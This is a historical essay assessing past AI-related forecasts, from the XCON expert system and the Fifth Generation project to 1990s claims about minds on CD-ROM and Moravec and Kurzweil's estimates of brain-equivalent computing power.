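In December 1978 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University started work on an expert system for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC let customers choose among about 400 components for its VAX-11/780 computer. A typical system contained about 90 of them, and most systems were unique. DEC had tried and failed several times to automate order checking with conventional programs. McDermott's program, R1, also known as XCON, added missing parts to orders and drew diagrams to show technicians where everything went.

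R1 avoided the combinatorial explosion that had stopped earlier programs. McDermott reports in *R1* (1980) that the program applied an average of 1,056 rules to each order, and that about three different rules could follow any given rule. There were far too many possible sequences to try them all, but R1 rarely had to try more than one. Its rules contained enough knowledge about VAX computers for it to pick an acceptable step each time, though that knowledge was useless for anything else.

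In late 1979 six experts checked R1's work on 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. DEC began using the program regularly in January 1980. Russell and Norvig write that by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year, though it is unclear whether the estimate allows for the cost of running and updating R1. They add that nearly every major US corporation set up its own AI group.

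R1 was a poor guide to what those groups could expect. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and was saving an estimated $10 million a year, or about $100,000 per system, one four-hundredth of what R1 saved. There may have been other big successes. The memoir *AI memories* recalls a man from United Airlines who told a small conference in 1984 that a pricing system was earning the airline over $100 million a year. The writer assumed the man had misspoken. By contrast, the standard demonstration at Teknowledge, an expert system company, used about 40 rules to choose a wine.

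### The cost of the rules

McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981) explains that the first version of R1 took three months of one person's work and had about 250 rules. It could configure simple orders, and McDermott guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had 750 rules. Special situations had required twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

McDermott could not get this knowledge by asking the experts for a list, because they noticed what was missing only when they saw R1 make a mistake. For two parts of the task, they swore they had told him everything relevant when they had not.

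After the successful test, people at DEC expected R1 to configure at least 90% of orders correctly before long. From May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The reports fell fairly evenly into five groups, two of which were human errors: entering the order wrongly and misunderstanding the result. If each report concerned a different order, R1 was at fault in about 24% of orders. McDermott had promised only 75% accuracy, so the program roughly met its specification, but it disappointed its users. The 50 test orders had covered a tiny fraction of the combinations customers could order.

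By the end of 1980, R1 had about 850 rules and DEC had 12 people maintaining it. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, put the program at 6,200 rules and estimated that about half of them changed every year. That is about 3,100 rules a year, or 12 every working day, and four times as many as the whole program contained when the experts tested it. R1 still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, and DEC was rewriting it in a new language designed for easier maintenance. Wright (1993) calls the effort of keeping the rules current and consistent the most serious drawback of R1's approach.

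DEC could justify this expense because the task was valuable and came up often. McDermott also thought he had been lucky in his choice of computer. He had nearly started with DEC's older PDP-11 line, which had more than ten times as many components and less specific rules for combining them. If he had, he wrote, DEC would probably never have adopted R1. Companies that started their own projects after hearing about R1 were generalizing from a task that happened to be the right size.

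### The Fifth Generation project

In 1981 Japan announced a ten-year plan to build "Fifth Generation" computers. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry organised the work with the country's main electronics firms. Ordinary computers of the time carried out one step after another, but the new machines would carry out many at once. Their programmers would use a logic language, in which they would write down facts and rules and the computer would derive what follows. The two ideas seemed to suit each other because, for example, if a conclusion depends on four conditions, four processors can check one each.

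Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had co-founded two AI companies, and the science writer Pamela McCorduck made the project famous in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*. According to its jacket, the machines would be able to "reason, draw conclusions, make judgments, and even understand the written and spoken word". Tohru Moto-oka, the project's nominal head, went further and wrote that the computers would take over physical labour and eliminate "distortions in values".

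Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in October 1983. He thought the prospects of full success were very dim if words such as "judgment" had their usual meanings. He expected the Japanese to produce impressive machines within ten years, but none far ahead of American ones.

The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992, having cost about ¥50 billion (roughly $400 million). Its engineers had built several parallel computers for logic programs, the largest with 512 processors, along with the software to run them. Defenders could point out that this was the technical goal, and that the project had trained many researchers. Outsiders who remembered the promises of machines capable of judgment and speech called it a failure. Industry had little use for the machines because ordinary computers had become much faster. Both verdicts on the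 project are fair, but it was the broader promises that had alarmed other governments.

Even a complete technical success would not have solved the hardest problem, which was obtaining rules and keeping them up to date. R1's builders had struggled with both tasks, and a faster machine does neither. At a conference in 1984, the AI researcher B. Chandrasekaran criticised colleagues who looked at existing systems and concluded that "all it takes is more architecture, faster systems".

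### The American and British responses

American companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), to keep up with Japan. In Britain the Alvey programme, with a budget of about £350 million, restored the AI funding that the government had cut after the Lighthill report. DARPA started the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years on military computing, including self-driving vehicles. Feigenbaum and McCorduck wanted an American effort on the scale of the moon landing.

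The American and British AI programmes were largely reactions to Japan's, so they showed mainly that governments and companies were afraid of falling behind. An investor in 1984 might instead have taken the four large programmes in these three countries as strong evidence that AI was about to succeed.

None of these programmes produced the general advance their supporters had hoped for, though all of them funded useful research. DARPA cut its AI spending in the late 1980s and dropped its autonomous land vehicle. MCC's best-known AI project was Cyc, which Doug Lenat began in 1984 because expert systems failed outside their own subjects. He wanted to write down enough common sense for a program to use when its specialised rules did not apply, and he expected that Cyc would eventually be able to learn by reading. Over the following decades his team spent some 2,000 person-years entering about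 30 million statements, but Cyc never became able to take over the work.

### Warnings in 1984

Some researchers expected trouble well before the boom ended. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a discussion that Drew McDermott of Yale (not the John McDermott who built R1) chaired at the 1984 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). He described a worst case in which, five years later, the Strategic Computing Initiative had collapsed, the Fifth Generation project had gone nowhere, every start-up had failed, and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter". He didn't think this, or even a milder version, was very likely.

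Roger Schank, also of Yale, explained how it might come about. Large companies were setting up AI groups, but there were too few trained researchers, so many of them were staffed with people who had read a book on the subject. These groups would produce less than their employers expected, and the companies' presidents would complain to senior officials at the Defense Department, who could cut off research funding. Schank admitted he had made promises too. Ten years earlier he had thought he could solve certain problems within ten years, and he now suspected fifty might not be enough.

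John McDermott, also on the panel, doubted that disappointment would lead to a backlash. He reasoned that customers would still be pleased with a helpful program, even if it was less helpful than they had hoped. Someone in the audience then asked him for successful expert systems other than R1, the industry's most famous product, which he had built. He named several, but even after four years of rapid growth in the industry, he did not know how much their owners used them or what they saved, apart from a few at DEC.

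Ron Ohlander of DARPA predicted that there would soon be a "shakeout" among AI hardware makers and expert system companies, but he expected the government to maintain its funding and probably increase it. The shakeout happened, but DARPA's funding fell short of his forecast.

Later accounts have misreported who gave the warning at the 1984 meeting. An archived copy of Wikipedia's *AI winter* names Schank and Marvin Minsky. Minsky was not on the panel, though he held similar views and may have expressed them elsewhere at the conference.

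### The second AI winter

The makers of Lisp machines were among the first to suffer. Lisp machines were expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language that most American AI researchers used. Their market collapsed around 1987, when cheaper general-purpose workstations could run the same programs well enough. Symbolics, the best-known manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1993.

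R1 had been an early sign that commercial users might not need special hardware. It ran on DEC's own computers, and by 1981 DEC was replacing the Lisp software underneath it with a version in another language. McDermott expected this to cut the time for an average order from about 15 minutes to 1.5.

In March 1988 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, wrote in *AI*, a column for the trade magazine Manufacturing Engineering, that expert systems had "recently entered the bust side" of another boom (Brooks, 1988). He called the systems mildly successful in industry but extremely brittle when the world differed from what their rules covered. He thought they were "here to stay" but would not solve all the world's problems. He also identified neural networks as the next fashion and warned against expecting too much of them. As a caution, he wrote that a distinguished Stanford professor had predicted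 in 1962 that computer programming would be obsolete by 1963, because people would simply talk to neural networks in English.

When Brooks republished the column 37 years later, he went back to its source, a paper by the professor, Bernard Widrow. Widrow wrote that people would teach a new type of computer "with the language of men, not with machine language", and he planned to enlarge his machine to about 1,500 adjustable connections within a year. Brooks had inferred that the language was English and that the enlarged machine was the one people would converse with, and he now admitted "overstating the things that I said he was overstating". He still considers Widrow's claims wildly premature, since today's language models needed decades more research and over a billion times as many connections. But the 1963 deadline was largely Brooks's own invention, and a reader who had only the column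 would have counted it as a failed forecast.

The second winter was milder than Drew McDermott's worst case. *Whither AI*, a look back at the AAAI's problems in 1993 to 1995, describes unmet expectations and continuing worry about a winter, but researchers were still working and planning new projects. A commenter on Brooks's website points out that rule-based programs remain common in business software, though nobody calls them expert systems any more, so counting only products sold under the old name would exaggerate the failure.

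### What the boom promised

Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about profitable narrow programs rather than human-level AI, though he calls the evidence mixed. Of the forecasts he examined, only three published between 1971 and 1992 gave a date for something like human-level AI. All three extrapolated trends in computing power and had little to do with expert systems. A 1984 Fortune article called expert systems the biggest technology craze since genetic engineering, but even its sceptical passages were about whether the programs would often outperform human experts at specialised jobs.

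Some expectations were higher. Fortune opened a 1982 article by asking whether AI researchers were close to a breakthrough to genuine intelligence, though the rest of the article described how hard it was to make even simple programs work. Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrote that the burden of producing the world's future knowledge would pass "from human heads to machine artifacts". Schank told the 1984 panel about a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert system companies because he believed an expert system contained everything a person knows.

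Muehlhauser is probably right about what most companies thought they were buying. But his count of dated forecasts would miss Moto-oka's promises, and the Fifth Generation project had a ten-year plan to build machines that would understand speech and make judgments. Such machines would fall short of human-level AI but do far more than check computer orders.

The main failed forecast was about commercial growth. Investors and managers saw that R1 saved DEC a lot of money and expected similar returns from hundreds of other tasks. They did not account for how few tasks were as narrow and valuable as DEC's, or how much it would cost to keep the rules current. Their losses are good evidence against projecting an industry's revenue from its best early product, but much weaker evidence about forecasts of when machines will match human intelligence, because hardly anyone in the expert system business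 had given a date for that.

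## A human mind on a compact disc, 1986 to 1996

In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Landauer published an estimate of how much information an ordinary person remembers in total. That amount would fit on a compact disc. This may be one reason people sometimes recall the 1990s as a time when futurists promised that human minds would soon be on CD-ROM.

A few web searches turned up no first-hand statement from the period that gives a date for putting a human mind on a disc. This is only weak evidence that nobody made such a promise, since much of what magazines, television and mailing lists carried in those years is not online. But several prominent people made related claims. A computer scientist wrote that a lifetime of learned memories would fit on a compact disc. A biologist imagined holding up a disc containing a genome and calling it a human being. A roboticist described how to move a mind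 into a computer and keep a backup, and a British Telecom researcher announced "the end of death". Someone who half remembered all four could easily recall a promise that none of them made, much as Brooks attributed to Widrow a deadline that Widrow had never set.

The disc was a natural unit of comparison because it held about 650 megabytes (MB), more than the hard disk of a typical home computer in 1994, and was selling well. In 1995 Steve Steinberg of Wired magazine wrote that CD-ROM drives were outselling accounts for online services and that such media would "be with us for a long time", according to a database of old predictions at Elon University.

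### Two bits a second

Landauer worked at Bell Communications Research, a telephone research company. In *How Much Do People Remember?* (Landauer, 1986), he estimated the "functional information content" of an adult's memory in several ways. He based some estimates on how fast people take information into very long-term memory and how fast they lose it. For others, he worked back from what people can do to how much they must have stored to do it.

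Two years later, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle explained the measurements of input to a wider audience in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (1988). According to Merkle, Landauer treated memory as a telephone line that carries information from the past to the future, so that he could compare what went in with what came out. Landauer collected experiments, his own and other people's, in which volunteers read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, sentences, short passages of music and nonsense syllables. Minutes to days later, the experimenters tested them, often with true/false or multiple-choice questions that even a vague memory would help to answer. Often a second group took the same test without having seen the material. Landauer used the difference between the two groups' scores to exclude what an intelligent person could have guessed, then divided the amount remembered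 by the time spent memorising.

A bit is the answer to one yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose you look at a photograph for five seconds, and the next day you can reliably pick it out from 1,024 similar ones. Ten yes/no questions, each halving the set, can single out one picture in 1,024, so you have shown that you remember ten bits, or two for each second of looking. The photograph might take up several million bits on a computer, but the test measures only what you need to tell it apart from the others. It also does not show how many nerve cells you used to remember it.

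Landauer found a rate of very nearly two bits per second for pictures, words and music alike. Over a lifetime this comes to a little over a billion bits, and his other methods gave totals of about the same size. The scientist Robert Hooke had reached a similar figure in 1666 by estimating how fast he thought and multiplying by his lifespan. Westbury (2015) reports that Hooke's estimate was equivalent to two billion bits for himself and 100 million for an average person.

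Merkle thought Landauer's figure was probably accurate only to within a factor of ten, which was still a large improvement on the much wider range of earlier estimates. Counting synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and allowing a few bits for each gave anywhere from 10¹³ to over 10¹⁵ bits. The mathematician John von Neumann had arrived at 10²⁰ by counting every nerve impulse in a lifetime.

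Merkle mentions that Landauer did not measure the rate at which people learn to ride a bicycle, or working memory, which holds what someone is thinking about at the moment. Even so, Merkle concluded that engineers could build a device with human skills using "little more hardware than we now have", if only they knew how to organise it. This doesn't follow, because Landauer had measured how much people retain, and a machine with human skills also needs whatever lets people see, speak and reason with what they have retained. Working out how to organise the hardware was also most of the problem, as meeting a similar condition had been for the Dartmouth group in 1955.

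### Minsky's sum

The compact disc entered the argument in October 1994, in an article for Scientific American. Minsky (1994), in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, took Landauer's two bits a second and supposed that someone kept it up for twelve hours a day for 100 years:

- Twelve hours is 43,200 seconds, which gives 86,400 bits a day.
- A hundred years is about 36,500 days, which gives about 3.2 billion bits.
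- Eight bits make a byte, so the total is about 394 MB, or 61% of a 650 MB disc.

Minsky rounded this to three billion bits and pointed out that an ordinary compact disc could already hold more. To check the rate, he noted that nobody seems to have memorised a hundred books word for word. He put the complete works of Shakespeare at 130 million bits, which would take over four years to learn at Landauer's rate.

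Minsky's estimate is generous in some ways. Nobody learns at full speed for twelve hours a day until the age of 100, and he made no allowance for forgetting, so his total is about three times Landauer's. But the claim that it all fits on one disc is not very robust, because if people take in four bits a second, the total is 788 MB and needs a second disc. He also had no good figures for skills such as painting or skiing, but saw no reason why they should be different.

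The passage's only forecast with a date is that the same amount of information should fit on a single computer chip "in a decade or so". This came true roughly on time, when flash memory chips passed three billion bits in the mid-2000s.

Minsky did not think that a disc full of memories would be a mind. To replace a brain, he wrote, engineers would need to know how each synapse relates to the two cells it joins, and how these structures respond to the electric fields, hormones and other chemicals around them. He called this "no small requirement", but offered a reason to think it manageable. Biological systems generally work even when the details of their smaller parts vary, so a copy would need to reproduce only the effects that each part has on the others. He expected people to replace their brains eventually, using machines that place individual atoms. He gave no date for this, and only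 a rough one for the machines, "in the decades to come".

### Three things to store

Describing a person's brain takes much more data than listing everything that person could recognise on a test. A reasonable starting point for the description is the strength of every synapse. Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* puts the number of synapses at some 100 trillion, and their strengths vary over a range instead of being on or off. If each strength takes four bits, which is one reading of Merkle's "a few", the total is 400 trillion bits, or 50 terabytes (TB; one terabyte is a million megabytes), which would fill about 77,000 discs.

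These strengths would be useless without a record of which cells each synapse connects. The brain has about 100 billion nerve cells, so identifying one takes 37 bits. If the file lists the synapses cell by cell, each entry needs a 37-bit address for the cell at the other end, and the total rises to about 510 TB, or 790,000 discs. Nerve cells connect mostly to their neighbours, so a clever format could reduce that total a good deal.

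To get this information, someone would have to image the brain in enough detail to see the synapses. Suppose an electron microscope images it in slices 30 nanometres thick, with pixels 4 nanometres wide, roughly the resolution that brain mappers use. Each pixel covers 480 cubic nanometres of tissue, so a cubic millimetre contains about 2.1 × 10¹⁵ pixels. At one byte each, they take up 2,100 TB. A brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would need 2.5 billion TB.

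| What goes on the discs | Size | Discs of 650 MB |
|---|---|---|
| A lifetime of testable memories, on Minsky's sum | 394 MB | 1 |
| Strengths of 100 trillion synapses, at 4 bits each | 50 TB | 77,000 |
| The same, with the address of a connected cell for each | 510 TB | 790,000 |
| Electron microscope images of the whole brain | 2.5 billion TB | 3.8 trillion |

The images could be deleted once someone had traced the wiring, so the last row shows the storage needed to make a copy, not the size of the finished copy. The images might not be enough, because they show the shape of a synapse and Minsky wanted to know how it behaves. Nobody has yet imaged a whole human brain at this resolution.

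Landauer knew that his figure was tiny compared with the brain's capacity. He suggested that the extra "hardware" may be what lets people retrieve facts flexibly and creatively. If he was right, someone who kept only the billion bits would lose the ability to use them. His estimate is therefore poor support for the idea of a mind on a disc, though it is the best scientific basis the idea ever had.

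### Gilbert's disc

In the late 1980s many researchers opposed the Human Genome Project, the plan to read the full sequence of human DNA, because of its cost. Its supporters promoted it in vivid terms. On American television in 1988, the biologist Eric Lander pulled a book from a shelf and described the sequence as each person's "Book of Life". At about the same time Walter Gilbert, a molecular biologist and Nobel laureate, forecast that people would before long be able to pull out a compact disc and say, "Here is a human being; it's me!" *The New Industrialized Approach to Biology* quotes the line in a review of a teaching CD-ROM.

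His claim about storage was nearly right. DNA has four kinds of base, so each base takes two bits to store. Three billion bases therefore take 750 MB, about 15% more than a 650 MB disc holds, but light compression would make them fit. Biologists could soon sequence an individual's genome, too. Craig Venter, who founded the private company that competed with the public genome project, published his own genome with colleagues in 2007.

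Gilbert overreached in calling a genome on a compact disc a human being. A genome contains none of its owner's memories, and identical twins have almost the same one. Venter argues in the teaching material that cloning happens naturally in twins, and that people are foolish to think it could recreate the same person.

Gilbert's disc and Minsky's are easy to confuse, because Gilbert's holds three billion bases and Minsky's three billion bits, and both men were writing about what makes up a person. No document shows that anyone did confuse them, but "a human being on a CD" is much closer to Gilbert's words than to Minsky's.

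### Moving a mind into a machine

Neither of them described how to get a mind out of a head. The roboticist Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon did, in an essay that appeared in the same year as Landauer's paper. In the procedure that Moravec (1986), in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, proposes, the patient lies awake in an operating room beside a computer powerful enough to run a human mind:

1. A robot surgeon scans a clump of about 100 nerve cells near the surface of the brain, without damaging it, and works out its structure and chemistry.
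2. The surgeon writes a program that models the clump and runs it on the computer, feeding it the same inputs as the real cells.
3. The patient and the surgeon check that the simulation matches.
4. The surgeon fits tiny relays around the clump. When the patient presses a button, the simulation takes over from the cells, and the patient should notice no difference.
5. The surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the cells and moves on to the next clump.

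At the end of Moravec's operation the skull is empty and the patient, conscious throughout, is running on the computer. A brain of 100 billion nerve cells would contain a billion clumps of 100. At one minute each, the operation would take 1,900 years, so the surgeon would have to treat enormous numbers of clumps at once. A greater difficulty is that Moravec assumes someone can write an accurate program for any clump after scanning it, which would mean that most of neuroscience was already finished.

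Moravec also described gentler methods. In one, a person wears a computer, perhaps in the form of a pair of glasses, that watches and listens for years until it can imitate its owner. When the owner dies, the computer takes over.

Once the mind was a program, its owner could copy it to "some future equivalent of magnetic tape" and restore it into a blank computer after an accident. Moravec counted the restored copy as the same person because he thought a person is a pattern, like a message that stays the same however many times someone prints it. On this view, a tape of the pattern preserves the person, except for whatever happened since the last backup. His opponents thought the copy would be an impostor and the original would still be dead. The dispute explains why people who talked about living for ever talked so much about storage media, but it has no bearing on when anyone could build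 the equipment.

In 1986 Moravec called all this a real possibility "for the foreseeable future" but set no date. He did predict when computers would have the power of a brain, but that is a different claim. He came closer to setting a date in *Souls in Silicon* (Pohl and Moravec, 1993), an article written with the science fiction writer Frederik Pohl for the November 1993 issue of Omni. Half of the article is a story in which surgeons slide a fine comb with ten billion contacts into the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. A computer in a helmet monitors the signals passing through it, gradually learns to reproduce them, and carries on when the brain dies. The story is set "20 to 50 years from today", which means between 2013 and 2043.

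Of these statements, this one comes closest to a dated promise of uploading, and it has not failed yet. Pohl and Moravec also hedged it heavily. They warned that the procedure "may take much longer" than 2001, that the comb would not directly reach parts of the brain such as the cerebellum, and that nobody knew how to connect wires to nerves whose signals are partly chemical. If it could be done at all, they thought it "a good gambling bet" that something like it would be real within a few computer generations. As encouragement, they cited nuclear power, spaceships, television and robots, all of which had once been science fiction. But they chose these examples because they came true, and a fair comparison would also include science fiction ideas that were never realized.

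Uploading's keenest supporters were among the Extropians, a largely Californian group who hoped technology would remove the limits on human life and intelligence. Their magazine, Extropy, published Merkle's "Uploading Consciousness" in 1993 and, in 1994, an article by the economist Robin Hanson about a world of uploads. Filiss, who wanted the movement to rely on critical rather than wishful thinking, listed both as references in a sceptical essay. Wired introduced the group to a much larger readership in October 1994, the same month as Minsky's article.

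The Extropians would be a likely source of any promise to put minds on CD-ROM by a certain year, but at least one contributor to their mailing list was careful to separate what people can recall from the structure of the brain. In *Re: "Who Do We Think We Are?"*, Robert uses Landauer's few hundred megabytes for the former and counts about 100 trillion connections for the latter. He warns readers to take all such figures "with a *very* large grain of salt". One post is little evidence of what the other Extropians believed, and newspaper readers would not have seen it.

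William J. Mitchell, dean of architecture at MIT, asked in his 1994 book *City of Bits* whether people could "hack immortality" by storing their online identities permanently on disk, and whether resurrection would amount to restoring from a backup. Elon University's database lists this passage under the heading "Prediction", although Mitchell only asked questions.

### The Soul Catcher

In July 1996 British Telecom (BT) put a date on its forecast, which the others had avoided doing. Chris Winter, who led the company's artificial life team, described a memory chip called the Soul Catcher that surgeons would implant behind the eye and connect to the optic nerve. Like an aircraft's black box, it would record everything its owner experienced, from birth to death. Police could use it to relive an attack from the victim's point of view. "This is the end of death, immortality in the truest sense,"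 Winter said, as quoted in The Irish Times' *A la recherche du temps perdu*. He also thought that by combining the recording with the person's genetic information, "we could recreate a person physically, emotionally and spiritually". This would in effect combine Gilbert's disc with a much larger version of Minsky's.

The BT researchers expected chips that could hold 10 million MB, or 10 TB, within 30 years. According to Brown's article *Silicon souls* in The Independent, they got this figure by assuming that the capacity of memory chips would keep growing a hundredfold every decade, as it had for the previous twenty years. Three decades of such growth would multiply capacity by a million, taking the memory chip in an average 1996 PC to a little under 10 TB.

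It is less clear why 10 TB should be enough for a life. Spread over 80 years of sixteen-hour days, it allows about 48,000 bits a second for all the senses together, roughly the speed of a late-1990s dial-up modem. The optic nerve of one eye has about a million fibres. Even if each carried only one bit a second, a very low assumption, one eye would fill the chip in less than four years. Brown saw that this was not a serious objection, since the owner could change the chip every year, or every day.

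The serious objection came from a neuroscientist at the Open University, who told the Guardian that the information on the chip "would be meaningless", because one would have to understand what was happening in millions of nerve cells across the brain. The Irish Times gives his name as Ken Rose, probably a mistake for Steven Rose, who was professor of biology at the Open University and studied memory. The same article also misnames the novelist William Gibson as "Bruce".

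Brown collected similar objections. Fraser Watts, a psychologist who taught science and theology at Cambridge, told him that experience comes from the interaction between the senses and the brain, which constantly sends signals back to them. In a recording from someone else's eyes, the picture would swing left when they had looked left, wherever you tried to look. Doug Watt, a neuroscientist in Boston, added that the connections that memory depends on differ from one brain to another, because of both genes and experience. Two people who watch the same film receive nearly the same input but remember different things. Working out from the input what one of them remembers would require a model of that person's brain, which would make the chip largely unnecessary.

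These arguments are strong against the Soul Catcher, but Brown goes too far when he concludes from them that passing information unchanged between brain and computer is as impossible as eternal life. Watts and Watt showed that a record of the senses leaves out most of what makes up a mind, but not that the missing parts are impossible to copy. Moravec's surgeon, for instance, copies the brain itself.

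Later retellings of the announcement often give 2025 as the target year. Neither newspaper article mentions that year, and 30 years from July 1996 is July 2026, so the deadline has only just arrived. The forecast has to be judged in two parts.

The BT team's storage forecast came close. The largest flash memory chips on sale in 2025 held 2 trillion bits, or a quarter of a terabyte, about a fortieth of the forecast capacity. Capacity has grown closer to thirtyfold than a hundredfold per decade since 1996. But manufacturers can stack 32 of these chips in a fingernail-sized package that holds 8 TB. If the package counts as a chip, the forecast was nearly correct, and even the stricter result is respectable for a 30-year extrapolation.

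The forecast about recording a mind failed badly. The Irish Times attached the 30 years only to the chip's capacity, but Brown reports that a member of the team said people would relive the lives of others in perhaps three decades by playing back their recorded experiences. Nobody can do this in 2026. Neuralink first placed its implant in a human brain in 2024. The implant has 1,024 electrodes, about one for every thousand fibres in a single optic nerve, and it picks up signals for controlling a computer, not experiences. Nobody has recorded everything that passes along even one person's optic nerve for a day, let alone played it into someone else's brain. The word "perhaps" makes the error less serious, but the claim "This is the end of death" was unqualified.

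The BT team forecast a single date for storing a mind and for reading one, but they had a good trend only for storage, which was already improving. Cheaper memory did not make it easier to read a mind, because lack of storage had never been the obstacle.

BT's next well-known forecast of this kind, in 2005, set a later date. Ian Pearson, head of the company's futurology unit, thought people might be able to download themselves to a computer by the middle of the century, according to BetaNews' *Excuse Me, I Have To Download* (2005). He also thought a conscious computer could be available by 2020, but that year passed without a machine that researchers agreed was conscious. Pearson compared computers with brains by processing power instead of storage. He rated the new PlayStation 3 at 1% of a human brain and expected the PlayStation 5 to match a whole brain.

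## Dating human-level machines by computing power: Moravec and Kurzweil

Hans Moravec had already been using Pearson's method since the 1980s. The forecaster estimates how many operations a second a computer would need to do the brain's work, then extends the past trend in how much computing a dollar buys to find the year when a machine at a chosen price will reach that speed. The trend has been fairly regular for a century. The brain estimate is much less certain, and even a correct one gives a date only for the hardware.

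### From the retina to the brain

Moravec started with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers understood it well and had written programs that did similar work. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from his 1988 book *Mind Children*, reasoned as follows:

- About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each reports on one patch of the image about ten times a second, for instance that it contains an edge or a movement.
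- A computer vision program needs at least 100 instructions to produce one such report.
- A computer therefore needs 1 million × 10 × 100, or a billion, instructions a second to do the retina's job.
- The brain has about 1,000 times as many nerve cells as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec settled on a factor of 10,000 as a compromise, which gives 10 trillion instructions a second for the whole brain.

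On Moravec's graph, the computing power that a dollar bought had grown a thousandfold every 20 years since the start of the century. A typical desk computer was about a million times too slow to match the brain. At that rate the gap would take 40 years to close, so a personal computer would match the brain in about 2028. In *Mind Children* he predicted that a $1,000 computer would do so in 2030 and a $10 million supercomputer before 2010. The supercomputer date is earlier than his own trend allows, because the fastest commercial supercomputer was 10,000 times too slow, a gap that would take 27 years to close.

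Moravec's date depends heavily on the compromise factor. If he had scaled up by the number of nerve cells alone, he would have forecast that the personal computer would match the brain in about 2022. Volume alone would have given about 2035. He also had to assume that the rest of the brain works roughly as the retina does, which nobody could check.

A decade later, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) dropped the compromise and scaled by volume, which raised his estimate tenfold to 100 trillion instructions a second. He expected cheap machines to reach this in the 2020s. The date hardly moved because he thought computer performance had begun to double every year.

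Moravec checked his estimate against Deep Blue, whose chess chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running 3 trillion instructions a second, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, so their near-equal match supported the estimate. This support is weak because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and a third or a three-hundredth would have been about as plausible.

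### Kurzweil's higher estimate

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who had built businesses on text and speech recognition, used the same method but counted the connections between nerve cells. In *Live forever, uploading the human brain, closer than you think* (Psychology Today, 2000), he multiplied 100 billion cells by 1,000 connections per cell and 200 calculations a second per connection. The result was 20,000 trillion calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's 1998 figure and 2,000 times his 1988 figure.

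Much of the gap between their estimates comes from what each man thought the computer had to reproduce. Kurzweil counted the activity of every connection. Moravec estimated how few instructions an efficient program would need to get the same result as a group of about a thousand cells, and he acknowledged that his figure was probably too low for simulating the cells themselves.

On Moravec's original trend, computing power would take 22 years to grow by a factor of 2,000. Yet Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to reach his much higher figure by 2020, because he believed the growth of computing power was itself accelerating. A $1,000 computer in 2000 ran roughly a billion operations a second, so the speed available at that price would have to double about 24 times in 20 years, or once every ten months.

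### Machines on sale

Moravec counted instructions, single steps such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. Makers of supercomputers and graphics chips usually count floating-point operations, sums and products of numbers with a fractional part. A graphics chip can do thousands of these at once by applying one instruction to many numbers. Image processing and neural networks suit such chips, so the comparison below uses floating-point operations, though this somewhat overstates the machines' power.

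| Forecast | Operations a second | Machine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec 1988: $10 million supercomputer before 2010 | 10 trillion | System X at Virginia Tech, 2003, $5.2 million | Met |
| Moravec 1988: $1,000 computer by 2030 | 10 trillion | PlayStation 5, 2020, $499 | Met ten years early |
| Moravec 1998: cheap machines in the 2020s | 100 trillion | Nvidia RTX 5080 graphics card, 2025, $999 | Met at the low precision neural networks use; about half the target at standard precision |
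| Kurzweil 2000: $1,000 computer by 2020 | 20,000 trillion | None | Missed by a factor of about 1,500 at standard precision |

The last row uses a graphics card that cost about $1,000 in 2019 and did about 13 trillion operations a second. The blog post *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) finds a similar shortfall for an Apple workstation, but that machine cost more than $10,000.

Moravec's forecast looks much worse when judged by the number of instructions an ordinary processor runs. A chip with 16 cores, each completing perhaps four instructions per cycle at 5 billion cycles a second, runs 320 billion instructions a second, about a thirtieth of his 1988 figure and a three-hundredth of his 1998 one. The floating-point count is fairer, because he based his estimate on vision programs, which run well on graphics chips.

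Moravec's hardware forecasts were good and Kurzweil's was poor, but the accuracy of these forecasts only tests their assumptions about chips. It doesn't show whose estimate of the brain's computing power is right. The PlayStation 5 matches a whole brain by Moravec's 1988 figure, as Pearson expected, but falls short by a factor of about 2,000 by Kurzweil's.

### What Moravec predicted

Some readers remember Moravec as having predicted human-level AI for 2010, partly because of an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has long warned of danger from advanced AI. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) opens in 1988 with an imaginary Moravec who predicts "strong AI" in "2010 or thereabouts".

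Several people objected in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, traced the claim to the sentence in *Mind Children* about supercomputers. He read the book as predicting transformative effects somewhere between 2010 and 2030, with a wide margin of error. Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, skimmed the book and found predictions of human-equivalent computing power on a personal computer in 40 years and machines that surpass people in every important way within 50. The writer Gwern made a similar point about the 1998 paper, in which Moravec predicts only the hardware and treats it as a condition for starting the research. Yudkowsky replied that Moravec might have changed his argument by 1998, after seeing ten more years pass.

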